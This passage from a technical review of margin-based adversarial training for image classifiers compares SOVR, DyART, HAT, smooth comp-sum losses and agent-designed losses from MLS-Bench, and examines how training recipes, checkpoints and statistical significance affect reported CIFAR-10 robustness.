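Kanai and colleagues conclude that a larger weight on cross-entropy is a poor way to enlarge margins. Their method, switching one-vs-the-rest loss (SOVR), gives hard images a different loss. The one-vs-the-rest (OVR) loss treats a ten-class network as ten separate yes-or-no classifiers:

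OVR(x, y) = log(1 + exp(−z_y)) + Σ_{k≠y} log(1 + exp(z_k))

The OVR loss pushes the true logit above zero and every other logit below zero. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class true, its three terms are 0.13, 1.31 and 0.69, for a total of 2.13, while the cross-entropy is 0.41. The OVR loss is never smaller than the cross-entropy, and for random logits with ten classes it is about four times as large.

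The size of the loss is less important than how quickly its gradient fades. Kanai and colleagues analysed a single image whose logits start at zero and move freely down the gradient of the loss, with no network weights and no attack. After a long training time t, with a fixed weight w on the loss and K classes, the logit margins are approximately

OVR: 2 · log(wt)

cross-entropy: log(Kwt)

The ratio of the OVR margin to the cross-entropy margin approaches 2, whatever the weights. When the margin is m, the cross-entropy gradient has shrunk roughly in proportion to exp(−m). Under OVR, the true and wrong logits are each only m/2 from zero, so the gradient has shrunk in proportion to exp(−m/2) and the margin keeps growing faster. Weighting has so little effect on cross-entropy because, by these formulas, doubling the weight adds only log 2, or 0.69, to the margin, no matter how long training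 lasts.

The theorem might not have carried over to real networks, because they share weights between images and the attack changes as they train. In full adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the average logit margin under OVR was 1.87 times as large as under cross-entropy. The ratio was 1.78 on a WideResNet and 1.56 on CIFAR-100. With 100 classes, the factor K in its formula puts cross-entropy ahead at first, as the CIFAR-100 run also showed.

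Scale alone does not explain SOVR's larger margins, since the network's gradients did not grow significantly and it had a smaller share of flagged images than standard AT on CIFAR-10.

A training step with SOVR runs as follows:

1. Make the adversarial examples with PGD on cross-entropy, as in standard AT.
2. Compute the logit margin of each perturbed image and sort the batch.
3. Use OVR, multiplied by a constant c, on the M% of images with the smallest margins, and cross-entropy on the rest.
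4. Average the losses and update the weights.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best settings were M = 40 and c = 0.4. With these settings, about 51 images in a batch of 128 get the OVR loss. SOVR adds negligible computation because it needs no additional attack.

Using OVR on every image enlarges the training margins further but makes the network less robust on test images. As M rises from 0 to 100, the average margin on training images and the gap between training and test robust accuracy both keep growing. AutoAttack accuracy peaks at M = 40. Easy images already have large margins, and enlarging those margins mainly fits the training set more closely. Raising c too far causes the same overfitting.

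Focusing on images near the decision boundary can therefore improve robustness, but the form of the loss also matters. The fall in accuracy beyond M = 40 is good evidence that the choice of images matters. The evidence on the form of the loss is less direct, because SOVR differs from GAIRAT and MAIL in using OVR, in how it selects images, and in how much weight it leaves on easy ones. A cleaner test would compare OVR with weighted cross-entropy on the same selected 40% of images.

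Testing only with PGD would have hidden SOVR's advantage over standard AT and GAIRAT. On the ResNet-18, SOVR had 50.9% robust accuracy under PGD-100, lower than standard AT (52.5%) and GAIRAT (62.0%). Under the CW loss, SOVR had the highest robust accuracy at 51.5%, followed by standard AT at 50.0% and GAIRAT at 40.0%. The order was the same under AutoAttack.

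## Later losses that change the margin itself

MMA drops part of the margin's gradient, and GAIRAT and MAIL estimate distance to the boundary from attack steps or probabilities. Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) instead computes the input margin and its full gradient. Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), by contrast, addresses the concern that adversarial training makes some margins unnecessarily large. Smooth adversarial comp-sum losses, which come from learning theory, limit how much an attack can change the gaps between logits. DyART, HAT and the comp-sum losses were all tested with AutoAttack from the start.

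### How fast the boundary moves

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, define the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate at which the image's input margin grows during training. Let φ be the logit margin, x̂ the nearest boundary point to the image, and θ′ the rate at which training changes the weights. Under an L∞ limit,

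speed = ∇_θ φ(x̂) · θ′ / ‖∇_x φ(x̂)‖₁

The numerator is the rate at which the weight change raises the logit margin φ at x̂. The denominator is how much φ falls per unit distance as x̂ moves away from the image. Since φ has to stay at zero on the boundary, the two effects cancel, so dividing the numerator by the denominator gives the speed.

In the earlier linear example, φ = 3x_1 − x_2 + b and the L∞ margin is 0.4/4 = 0.1. If an update raises b by 0.1, the formula gives a margin increase of 0.1/4 = 0.025, which matches the new margin of 0.5/4 = 0.125. Unlike MMA's formula, this one covers the L∞ norm, and it also holds at a boundary point that is only locally the nearest.

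Xu and colleagues used the formula to examine single updates of standard AT at 8/255 on a batch of CIFAR-10 images. They started from two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one with no robustness and one with 42% robust accuracy under PGD-20. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255 on the first network, and to 29.4% on the second, even though the networks were training on those images.

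All images share the same weights, and an update only has to lower their average loss, so it can improve results on some images while worsening them on others. Ding and colleagues' analysis of standard AT implies that an ε larger than an image's margin can also cause this problem.

Xu and colleagues found that the share of vulnerable training images losing margin fell over full training runs but never reached zero. Robust overfitting still occurred despite this decline.

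### The DyART loss

DyART adds a cost for small margins to the clean cross-entropy. For a correctly classified image with margin R, the cost is

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r_0, and 0 otherwise

The slope of this cost is −exp(−αR), so enlarging a small margin lowers the loss more than enlarging a large one by the same amount. The difference is mild with the main CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and r_0 = 16/255, where the slope's size falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the cap.

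The gradient of the cost with respect to the weights is

−exp(−αR) · ∇_θ φ(x̂) / ‖∇_x φ(x̂)‖₁

Multiplying all logits by 10 multiplies both gradients of φ by 10 and leaves the ratio unchanged, so scaling up the logits cannot lower this loss.

Finding the exact nearest boundary point takes a separate gradient for each class at every search step. DyART needs only one backward pass per step because it uses the same kind of smooth maximum as MMA, (1/β) · log Σ_{k≠y} exp(β z_k), but with β = 5 instead of 1. On CIFAR-10, the larger β cuts the largest possible approximation error from 2.2 to 0.44, so the "soft" boundary lies closer to the true one.

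Training works as follows:

1. Train with ordinary cross-entropy for 10 epochs, because DyART needs correctly classified images to measure margins.
2. For each batch, select the images on the correct side of the soft boundary.
3. Search for each one's nearest soft boundary point with 20 steps of an adapted FAB attack, and discard the roughly 5% of points that fail a quality check.
4. Update the weights using the clean cross-entropy on all images plus λ times the margin cost.

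DyART has no KL term, so λ here is the weight of the margin cost, set to 1,000 in the main experiment. Margins are small numbers (8/255 is about 0.03), so the margin cost varies little and needs a large weight. Misclassified images contribute only to the clean cross-entropy.

### DyART's results and cost

Xu and colleagues trained all methods on a WideResNet-28-10 with weight averaging and tested them with AutoAttack:

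| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MART | 83.37% | 70.19% | 52.91% | 18.80% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| AWP | 84.27% | 70.82% | 53.92% | 20.40% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

At 8/255, DyART is 1.5 points more robust than standard AT with almost the same clean accuracy. It is only 0.4 points more robust than TRADES, but its clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher. MMA is less robust than standard AT even at 16/255, where it had a clear lead under PGD.

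The comparison favours DyART somewhat, because Xu and colleagues reported 12 settings for it on this network but mostly used existing settings for the other methods. All 12 beat standard AT at 8/255, but only six beat TRADES.

The results do not support the idea that DyART works because it favours small margins. With α = 0, which weights all margins below the cap equally, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.78%, compared with 54.69% for α = 3. Raising α to 8 increased clean accuracy to 86.36% but lowered robust accuracy to 53.93%.

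With α = 0, DyART's objective is also very close to MMA's, since both enlarge the average margin up to a cap and add clean cross-entropy. The gap of almost 11 points between them must therefore come largely from differences in implementation, including the boundary search, cap size and margin gradient.

DyART is slow. On a ResNet-18 with batches of 128, one update took 1.17 seconds, compared with 0.53 for standard AT and 0.57 for TRADES. A ten-step boundary search reduced DyART's time to 0.74 seconds.

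With 10 million generated images, DyART reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 63.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is 3.4 points below that of Cui and colleagues' TRADES baseline on the same architecture, though DyART used half as many generated images and a shorter training run than is usual with such data.

### Which parts of DyART matter

Brooks and colleagues started from a simpler margin loss and added parts of DyART to it. The simpler loss, by Elsayed and colleagues, is max(0, γ − R), where γ is the target margin. It estimates R at the clean image with the formula for linear models and treats the gradient norm in that formula as a constant during the weight update.

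They used VGG-16, an older and smaller network, without weight averaging or generated images. In the table, "burn-in" means a period of ordinary training first, and the attacks use ε = 8/255. Each row shows the network with the highest robust accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy:

| Training | Clean | APGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
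| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB search | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB search and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| Full DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Under APGD on cross-entropy, the version with burn-in and an exponential cost appears almost 16 points more robust than DyART, but AutoAttack breaks it on nearly every image. Inflated logits are a likely cause. Because the simple loss holds the gradient norm constant, training always pushes the logit gap wider, and a λ of 1,000 makes this push very strong. Attacking the network with rescaled logits would test this explanation.

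Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in, an exponential cost that penalizes small margins more heavily, and an accurate margin gradient all help, while a more accurate estimate of the margin does not necessarily help. AutoAttack results support only the conclusion about the gradient. Burn-in and the exponential cost improved results only under an attack that greatly overestimated robustness.

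Even the evidence for the gradient is indirect, because no version differs from DyART only in the gradient. The closest version uses FAB and the soft boundary, but it also lacks the exponential cost function and its much larger weight. A version of DyART without the division by ‖∇_x φ(x̂)‖₁ would be a cleaner test.

DyART can also produce a network with almost no robustness. The network that Brooks and colleagues selected for clean accuracy had 84.89% accuracy on clean images, 18.77% under APGD and 0.01% under AutoAttack. It used the same α, r_0 and λ as the robust DyART network.

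### HAT and margins that are too large

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, argue that adversarial training pushes the boundary needlessly far in some adversarial directions and that this lowers clean accuracy. To counter this, their method, HAT, trains on "helper" examples, which lie beyond the usual perturbation limit and often have a label other than the true one.

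As Yang and colleagues describe it, HAT adds one term to the TRADES loss. For each image x, it works as follows:

1. Run PGD on the network being trained to find a perturbation δ within ε.
2. Give x + δ to a second network, trained only on clean images, and record its label ỹ.
3. Double the perturbation to get the helper example x + 2δ.
4. Add the cross-entropy on the helper example, with ỹ as its label, to the TRADES loss.

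Suppose x is an image of a cat, δ changes pixels by up to 8/255, and the second network labels x + δ a dog. The TRADES terms train the model to predict "cat" at x + δ, while the helper term trains it to predict "dog" at x + 2δ, where pixels change by up to 16/255. Together they encourage a boundary between the two points. Without the helper term, nothing in the loss discourages a boundary much further from x.

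If the second network still labels x + δ "cat", the helper's label is also "cat", and the extra term pushes the boundary beyond x + 2δ. HAT therefore limits the margin only in directions where a network trained for clean accuracy changes its label.

The code release, *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (2022), uses 2.5 for the weight λ of the KL term and 0.5 for the helper term. Its results, together with a WideResNet-34-10 result from *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023), are:

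| Network on CIFAR-10 | ε | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 84.90% | 49.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 12/255 | 79.30% | 33.47% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 8/255 | 86.12% | 51.75% |
| PreActResNet-18, extra data | 8/255 | 86.86% | 57.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra data | 8/255 | 88.16% | 60.97% |

Robust accuracy under PGD was 52.02% for the ResNet-18 and 54.12% for the WideResNet-34-10. Both are within three percentage points of the AutoAttack results, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking.

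According to *HALO* (2025), HAT is about as robust as TRADES, with a better trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. But part of the difference may come from HAT's λ of 2.5, well below the usual 6 for TRADES. A fair test would compare HAT with TRADES over a range of λ.

### Smooth adversarial comp-sum losses

Mao, Mohri and Zhong approach the problem from learning theory in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023). A consistency bound guarantees that a network close to the lowest possible loss is also close to the lowest possible error. For a set H of networks that training can choose from, an H-consistency bound has the form

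error(h) − lowest error + M_error ≤ f(loss(h) − lowest loss + M_loss)

for every network h in H, where f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0. Each M is a minimizability gap, the difference between the lowest average loss a single network in H can achieve and the average achieved by choosing the best network separately for each input. The gap is zero if one network can be the best everywhere.

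For example, f(t) = √(2t) for ordinary cross-entropy with two classes, no attack and gaps of zero. A loss within 0.005 of the minimum therefore guarantees an error rate within 10 percentage points of the minimum. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) studies how fast such bounds grow for smooth losses.

Comp-sum losses apply a concave function Φ to a sum over the wrong classes. Write Δ_k = z_y − z_k for the gap between the true logit and the logit of wrong class k. With exponentials in the sum, the loss is

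Φ( Σ_{k≠y} exp(−Δ_k) )

Choosing Φ(u) = log(1 + u) gives cross-entropy. For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is the true one, the sum u is exp(−1) + exp(−2) ≈ 0.50, and the loss is log 1.50 ≈ 0.41.

The smooth adversarial version divides the gaps by a constant ρ and adds a penalty on how much an attack can change them:

Φ( Σ_{k≠y} exp(−Δ_k(x)/ρ) ) + ν · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖Δ(x + δ) − Δ(x)‖₂

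where Δ is the list of all the gaps and ν is a weight. Suppose an attack changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1.5, 1.7, 0.1). The gaps change from (1, 2) to (−0.2, 1.4), and the length of that change is √(1.2² + 0.6²) = 1.34.

For cross-entropy with ρ = 1, the loss on a perturbed image can exceed the clean loss by at most the length of this change. Here the perturbed cross-entropy is 0.90, below the bound of 0.41 + 1.34 = 1.75. So if ν is at least 1, minimising the new loss minimises an upper bound on the standard AT loss.

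Like TRADES, the loss has one term for the clean image and another for stability. But its stability term uses the true label, because it includes only the gaps between the true class and the others. This term also grows when the network scales up its logits, which counteracts the clean term's reward for inflating them.

Mao and colleagues prove H-consistency bounds for these losses and report robust accuracy under AutoAttack at least 0.6 points above TRADES in their settings. The bounds do not guarantee such a gain, because they assume that the inner maximum is computed exactly and do not guarantee that training will reach a low loss or that a low training loss will carry over to test images.

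### Losses designed by AI agents

In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent better machine learning methods. One of the benchmark's 140 tasks was to design an adversarial training method for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Agents could change the training attack and the loss, but not the data, architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule or test attacks. They could see code for standard AT, TRADES, MART and AWP, and had up to three test runs.

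Of the five models tested, only GPT-5.4 used the logit margin explicitly. Its training attack maximised cross-entropy plus a margin term, log(1 + exp(z_r − z_y)), where r is the strongest wrong class. Its loss had three parts: clean cross-entropy, a cross-entropy on the perturbed image with a target between the true label and the clean prediction, and the same margin term. Each image's weight in the last two parts was

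0.35 + 0.65 · max(1 − p_y, σ(−logit margin))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The expert reviewers called this the most distinctive of the five methods. However, the logit margin has no effect on this weight if both quantities come from the same softmax. In that case σ(−logit margin) equals p_r/(p_y + p_r), which can never exceed 1 − p_y. The maximum is always 1 − p_y, the factor MART already uses. The margin term does change the loss, but it is just cross-entropy restricted to the true class and its strongest rival.

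Of the five agents, Qwen 3.6 Plus had the best results on both CIFAR datasets and the worst on MNIST. It used a TRADES-style attack and combined clean cross-entropy, adversarial cross-entropy and a KL term. It weighted the last two terms by one minus the true class's probability on the perturbed image. The best CIFAR results among the agents therefore did not require an explicit margin term.

The benchmark scales each metric so that the worst human baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. Across the eight tasks on trustworthy learning, which include this one, the strongest human methods averaged 45.6, GPT-5.4 averaged 39.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged 31.2. These averages also cover tasks such as privacy and unlearning, so they are only a rough guide to adversarial training. The models are no longer current.

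### How large a margin should be

These losses make different assumptions about the value of a larger margin:

| Loss | What it rewards | Where the reward stops |
|---|---|---|
| DyART | Larger input margins on correctly classified images | At the cap r_0, usually 16/255 |
| HAT | Stable predictions within ε | Between ε and 2ε in directions that fool a network trained on clean images |
| Smooth comp-sum | Large logit gaps that change little within ε | No explicit cap on the input margin |
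| GPT-5.4's loss | Larger logit margins under attack | Never, though the reward shrinks |

In experiments with DyART, Xu and colleagues raised the cap r_0 from 16/255 to 20/255, with α = 0 and λ = 1,000. Clean accuracy fell from 85.10% to 82.23%. AutoAttack accuracy stayed at 54.8% at 8/255 and rose from 21.55% to 24.80% at 16/255. The larger cap is therefore useful only for defending against attacks well above 8/255.

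*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) gives a similar result for ReBAT, another adversarial training method. Raising the training ε to 10/255 after the first learning rate drop increased AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 50.91% at the best checkpoint, but lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%.

Both results fit HAT's premise that excess margin reduces clean accuracy. Neither experiment treated some directions differently from others, so they do not test HAT's more specific claim that the excess lies in certain directions. The SOVR experiments also suggest that excess logit margin is harmful, since enlarging logit margins on easy images as well as hard ones made the network less robust on test images.

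## Settings that change the result, and comparisons under one recipe

A change of recipe can raise robust accuracy more than a change of loss. The standard AT network that Mądry and colleagues released has 44.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) used the same loss in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, and their released network has 53.4%. That network is twice as wide and was trained with larger weight decay and early stopping. No margin-based loss has beaten standard AT by nine points under AutoAttack when both used the same recipe.

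### The checkpoint

Rice and colleagues repeated the original CIFAR-10 experiment for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy under PGD-10 reached 56.8% shortly after the first learning rate drop, then fell, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. In a similar run in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, a ResNet-18 ended with 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images.

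Robust overfitting also affects other datasets. The best checkpoint was 6.6 points more robust than the final checkpoints on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 6.7 points on CIFAR-100, and 22.8 points on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Clean training rarely has this problem, so many people keep the last checkpoint.

TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues ran its code for the full schedule, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end. The original TRADES code avoids this by stopping one epoch after the learning rate drops. The published lead of TRADES over standard AT therefore came partly from comparing an early-stopped network with one trained to the end. With early stopping, standard AT had 57.7% robust accuracy under the PGD-20 attack from the TRADES paper, compared with 56.6% for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone matches the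 gains of nearly all the newer methods.

Choosing the checkpoint on test images makes the result slightly too high, and choosing it on held-out training images avoids this with almost no loss of robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and stopped training when robust accuracy on them was highest. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Networks trained to the end with stronger data augmentation did worse, at 51.2% with cutout (which masks out a patch of each image) and 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of images).

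### Learning rate and weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, looked up the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods and found three common values. Nine methods used 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. They then trained a WideResNet-34-10 with each value, using standard AT and choosing the checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy:

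| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

The smaller values reduce robust accuracy by up to 5.8 points but hardly change clean accuracy, so the drop would not be visible in an ordinary training log.

The same increase in weight decay, from 0.0002 to 0.0005, raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES by 2.0 to 3.8 points, depending on the network and other settings. This helps explain the result of Rice and colleagues, who compared standard AT trained at 0.0005 with a TRADES network trained at 0.0002. Pang and colleagues found TRADES ahead of standard AT by 2.2 points when both used 0.0002 and by 1.6 points when both used 0.0005, but standard AT at 0.0005 was more robust than TRADES at 0.0002.

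Other optimiser settings can matter as much. The next table combines results from Pang and colleagues with results from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, for which Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust networks. All rows use standard AT. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-10 in the batch-size rows and under AutoAttack or a similar set of strong attacks in the other rows.

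| Change | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two tenfold learning rate drops → cosine schedule | WideResNet-28-10 | 50.8% → 47.5% |
| 200 epochs → 50 epochs | WideResNet-28-10 | 50.8% → 47.3% |
| SGD with momentum → Adam | ResNet-18 | 48.5% → 44.0% |
| Batch size 128 → 512, same learning rate | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.6% → 50.2% |
| Batch size 128 → 512, learning rate × 4 | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.6% → 55.5% |
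| No label smoothing → smoothing of 0.2 | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.2% → 53.0% |

Batch normalisation, which is easier to overlook, rescales a network's internal values using either the statistics of the current batch (train mode) or stored averages (eval mode). Generating the adversarial training examples in eval mode rather than train mode raised the WideResNet-34-10's clean accuracy from 86.1% to 87.4% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3 points.

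In the MART paper, Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the loss with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0002, but used 0.01 and 0.0035 for their main CIFAR-10 comparison. In ordinary SGD, each update shrinks the weights by the product of the two numbers, which is 0.002% in the tests of the loss and 0.0035% in the main comparison. The shrinkage therefore differs less than the weight decay settings do, but the steps along the gradient are ten times smaller in the main comparison. The tests therefore do not establish how much each part of the loss contributed to the main result.

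The main comparison also had a weak baseline. Its standard AT ResNet-18 had 47.6% robust accuracy under PGD-20, while *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports 52.8% for nearly the same architecture at its best checkpoint. Against that higher baseline, MART's lead shrinks from 8.0 points to 2.8, even before testing with a stronger attack.

MMA's original recipe was different again, with a learning rate of 0.3, a weight decay of 0.0002 and no early stopping.

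### The weight λ

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with MART and TRADES at values of λ from 0.5 to 50. MART was more robust under PGD-20 at every value, and its robust accuracy varied less with λ. They presented this as a benefit of treating misclassified images differently.

Much of the stability comes from the form of the two losses. When λ is close to zero, MART still trains on perturbed images with boosted cross-entropy, but TRADES becomes ordinary training on clean images and loses its robustness. When λ is large, MART's factor 1 − p_y(x) limits the KL term. For the correctly classified image from the earlier worked examples, raising λ to 50 makes the KL term 97% of the TRADES loss but only 66% of the MART loss.

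A wide safe range is useful to anyone who cannot run a search. But the sweep used only PGD-20, the attack most favorable to MART, and it does not cover clean accuracy, the main thing λ trades for robustness in TRADES. A different method could do best in a sweep with AutoAttack.

Standard AT has no λ, but its training ε can play a similar role. Gowal and colleagues raised it from 8/255 to 9.6/255 and still tested at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 50.8% to 51.8%, nearly matching TRADES at 51.9%, and clean accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 82.7% for TRADES. A comparison that tunes λ for a new loss should therefore also tune ε for standard AT.

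### Architecture and weight perturbation

Larger networks are more robust under every loss. With standard AT, Pang and colleagues measured 48.5% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 and 52.2% for a WideResNet-34-10. Gowal and colleagues found that a deeper network, WideResNet-46-15, was about one point more robust than a wider one, WideResNet-28-20, that took roughly as long to train. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang (2023) redesigned the network and reached 61.1% under AutoAttack without extra data, using 147 million parameters. The previous best was 60.1%, from a network with 267 million parameters.

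Weight averaging keeps a running average of the model's weights during training and uses it for testing. Gowal and colleagues found that it raised the robust accuracy of standard AT by 1.4 points, slightly more than the 1.1 points gained by switching to TRADES. It also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the choice of checkpoint matters less.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains toward weights for which small changes barely raise the loss, since such networks have a smaller gap between training and test robustness. After making the adversarial examples for a batch, it moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient at the new weights, and applies the update to the original ones. On the WideResNets, each layer's perturbation was at most 0.5% of the size of that layer's weights. With one perturbation step per batch,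 AWP adds about 8% to training time.

These are the AutoAttack results from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, with robust self-training (RST) in the last row:

| Training | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 52.6% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| MART | 51.1% | 54.2% |
| RST, 500,000 extra images | 59.5% | 60.1% |

The gain for MART is less certain than it looks, because the figure without AWP probably comes from the original MART recipe. With AWP, MART and standard AT are nearly equal, and TRADES is about two points ahead of both.

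*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes most of AWP's benefit to less robust overfitting. Consistent with this, AWP raised ResNet-18's PGD-20 accuracy by 10.3 points at the last checkpoint, from 44.4% to 54.7%, but by only 2.6 points at the best one. AWP should therefore help less when training already stops early. Too large a weight perturbation lowers robustness, because withstanding the weight changes then takes up the network's capacity.

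### Extra and synthetic data

More images help more than any loss does. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, labelled by an ordinary classifier, and trained a WideResNet-28-10 with three losses. They tested robustness with a set of strong attacks that agreed with AutoAttack to within 0.1 points on two known networks:

| Training | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
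|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 84.9% | 50.8% | 90.9% | 58.4% |
| TRADES | 82.7% | 51.9% | 88.4% | 59.5% |
| MART | 80.5% | 51.9% | 90.5% | 58.3% |

The extra images add 6 to 8 points of robust accuracy and also raise clean accuracy. The largest difference between losses in either setting is 1.2 points.

Details of the data can matter as much as the loss. Gowal and colleagues used a different classifier to select a new set of 500,000 images from the same collection, which raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points. Filling 70% rather than 50% of each batch with extra images added about one point. A set of one million images was slightly worse than 500,000, probably because the additional images resembled the CIFAR-10 classes less.

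Generated images avoid that limit. The WideResNet-94-16 that leads RobustBench was trained on 300 million of them and has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another entry starts from such a network and, after training, adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Its accuracy is 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the operation lowers this to 73.1%, so it ranks second.

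The leaderboard does not list the training loss, so the test by Cui and colleagues gives a better idea of what the loss adds with this kind of data. They replaced only the KL term of TRADES and gained half a point.

### How large a difference must be

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 · 0.5/10,000) = 0.005

or 0.5 points when p is near 50%. If two networks were tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.7 points, and a difference would have to exceed about 1.4 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

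Papers nearly always test both networks on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. Only the images on which one network succeeds and the other fails affect the difference. If these are 10% of the test set, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.10/10,000), or 0.3 points, and the threshold is about 0.6 points. AutoAttack records a result for each image, so anyone with both networks can count these images.

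This calculation treats the two networks as fixed, but a second training run would give different ones. Gowal and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-28-10 ten times with standard AT and obtained 50.80 ± 0.23% robust accuracy and 84.85 ± 1.20% clean accuracy. If the ± values are standard deviations, two single runs would have to differ by more than about 0.6 points in robust accuracy or 3.3 points in clean accuracy before chance became an unlikely explanation. Many papers report a change of one or two points in clean accuracy from one run per method, and on this network a change of that size could be due to chance.

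As a rule of thumb, a lead in AutoAttack accuracy counts if it is at least about 0.7 points with three runs per method, or at least one point with single runs. The 0.7-point threshold comes from an ordinary t-test with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

The threshold should be higher if one side had more attempts. If someone tries 12 settings that are all equally good, and single runs vary by 0.3 points, the best will look 0.5 points better than it is on average.

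### Losses compared under one recipe

Kanai and colleagues provide the widest comparison of margin-based losses under one recipe. They trained each method three times with PGD-10 at ε = 8/255, stopped early, and tested with AutoAttack. TSOVR is their combination of SOVR and TRADES, which uses the SOVR loss on clean images and adds the KL term. The CIFAR-10 results, with the standard deviation over three runs for robust accuracy, are:

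| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 81.6% | 48.0 ± 0.2% | 85.6% | 51.9 ± 0.5% |
| MART | 78.3% | 46.9 ± 0.3% | 81.5% | 50.4 ± 0.1% |
| MMA | 85.5% | 37.2 ± 0.9% | 87.8% | 43.1 ± 1% |
| GAIRAT | 78.7% | 37.7 ± 1% | 83.0% | 41.8 ± 0.6% |
| MAIL | 79.5% | 39.6 ± 0.4% | 82.2% | 43.3 ± 0.1% |
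| EWAT | 82.8% | 48.2 ± 0.7% | 86.0% | 51.6 ± 0.3% |
| TRADES | 82.5% | 48.8 ± 0.3% | 84.2% | 52.9 ± 0.3% |
| SOVR | 81.9% | 49.4 ± 0.3% | 85.0% | 53.1 ± 0.2% |
| TSOVR | 81.4% | 49.8 ± 0.1% | 83.1% | 53.3 ± 0.1% |

MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL are 8 to 11 points less robust than standard AT, a gap far too large to be random variation, though MMA does gain clean accuracy. MART is more than one point less robust than standard AT on both networks and also loses three to four points of clean accuracy. EWAT's results are indistinguishable from those of standard AT.

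SOVR beats standard AT by 1.4 points on the ResNet-18 and 1.2 on the WideResNet. It beats TRADES by only 0.6 and 0.2 points, which is too little to be meaningful.

The other two datasets, both with a ResNet-18, change the picture for MART:

| Training | SVHN, clean | SVHN, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 89.8% | 45.6 ± 0.4% | 53.0% | 23.7 ± 0.3% |
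| MART | 86.9% | 46.9 ± 0.3% | 49.2% | 23.9 ± 0.1% |
| MMA | 93.9% | 41.0 ± 1% | 60.6% | 18.4 ± 0.2% |
| GAIRAT | 89.9% | 37.6 ± 0.6% | 52.0% | 19.8 ± 0.5% |
| MAIL | 89.4% | 41.2 ± 0.3% | 46.5% | 16.7 ± 0.3% |
| EWAT | 90.2% | 47.6 ± 0.4% | 54.2% | 23.5 ± 0.1% |
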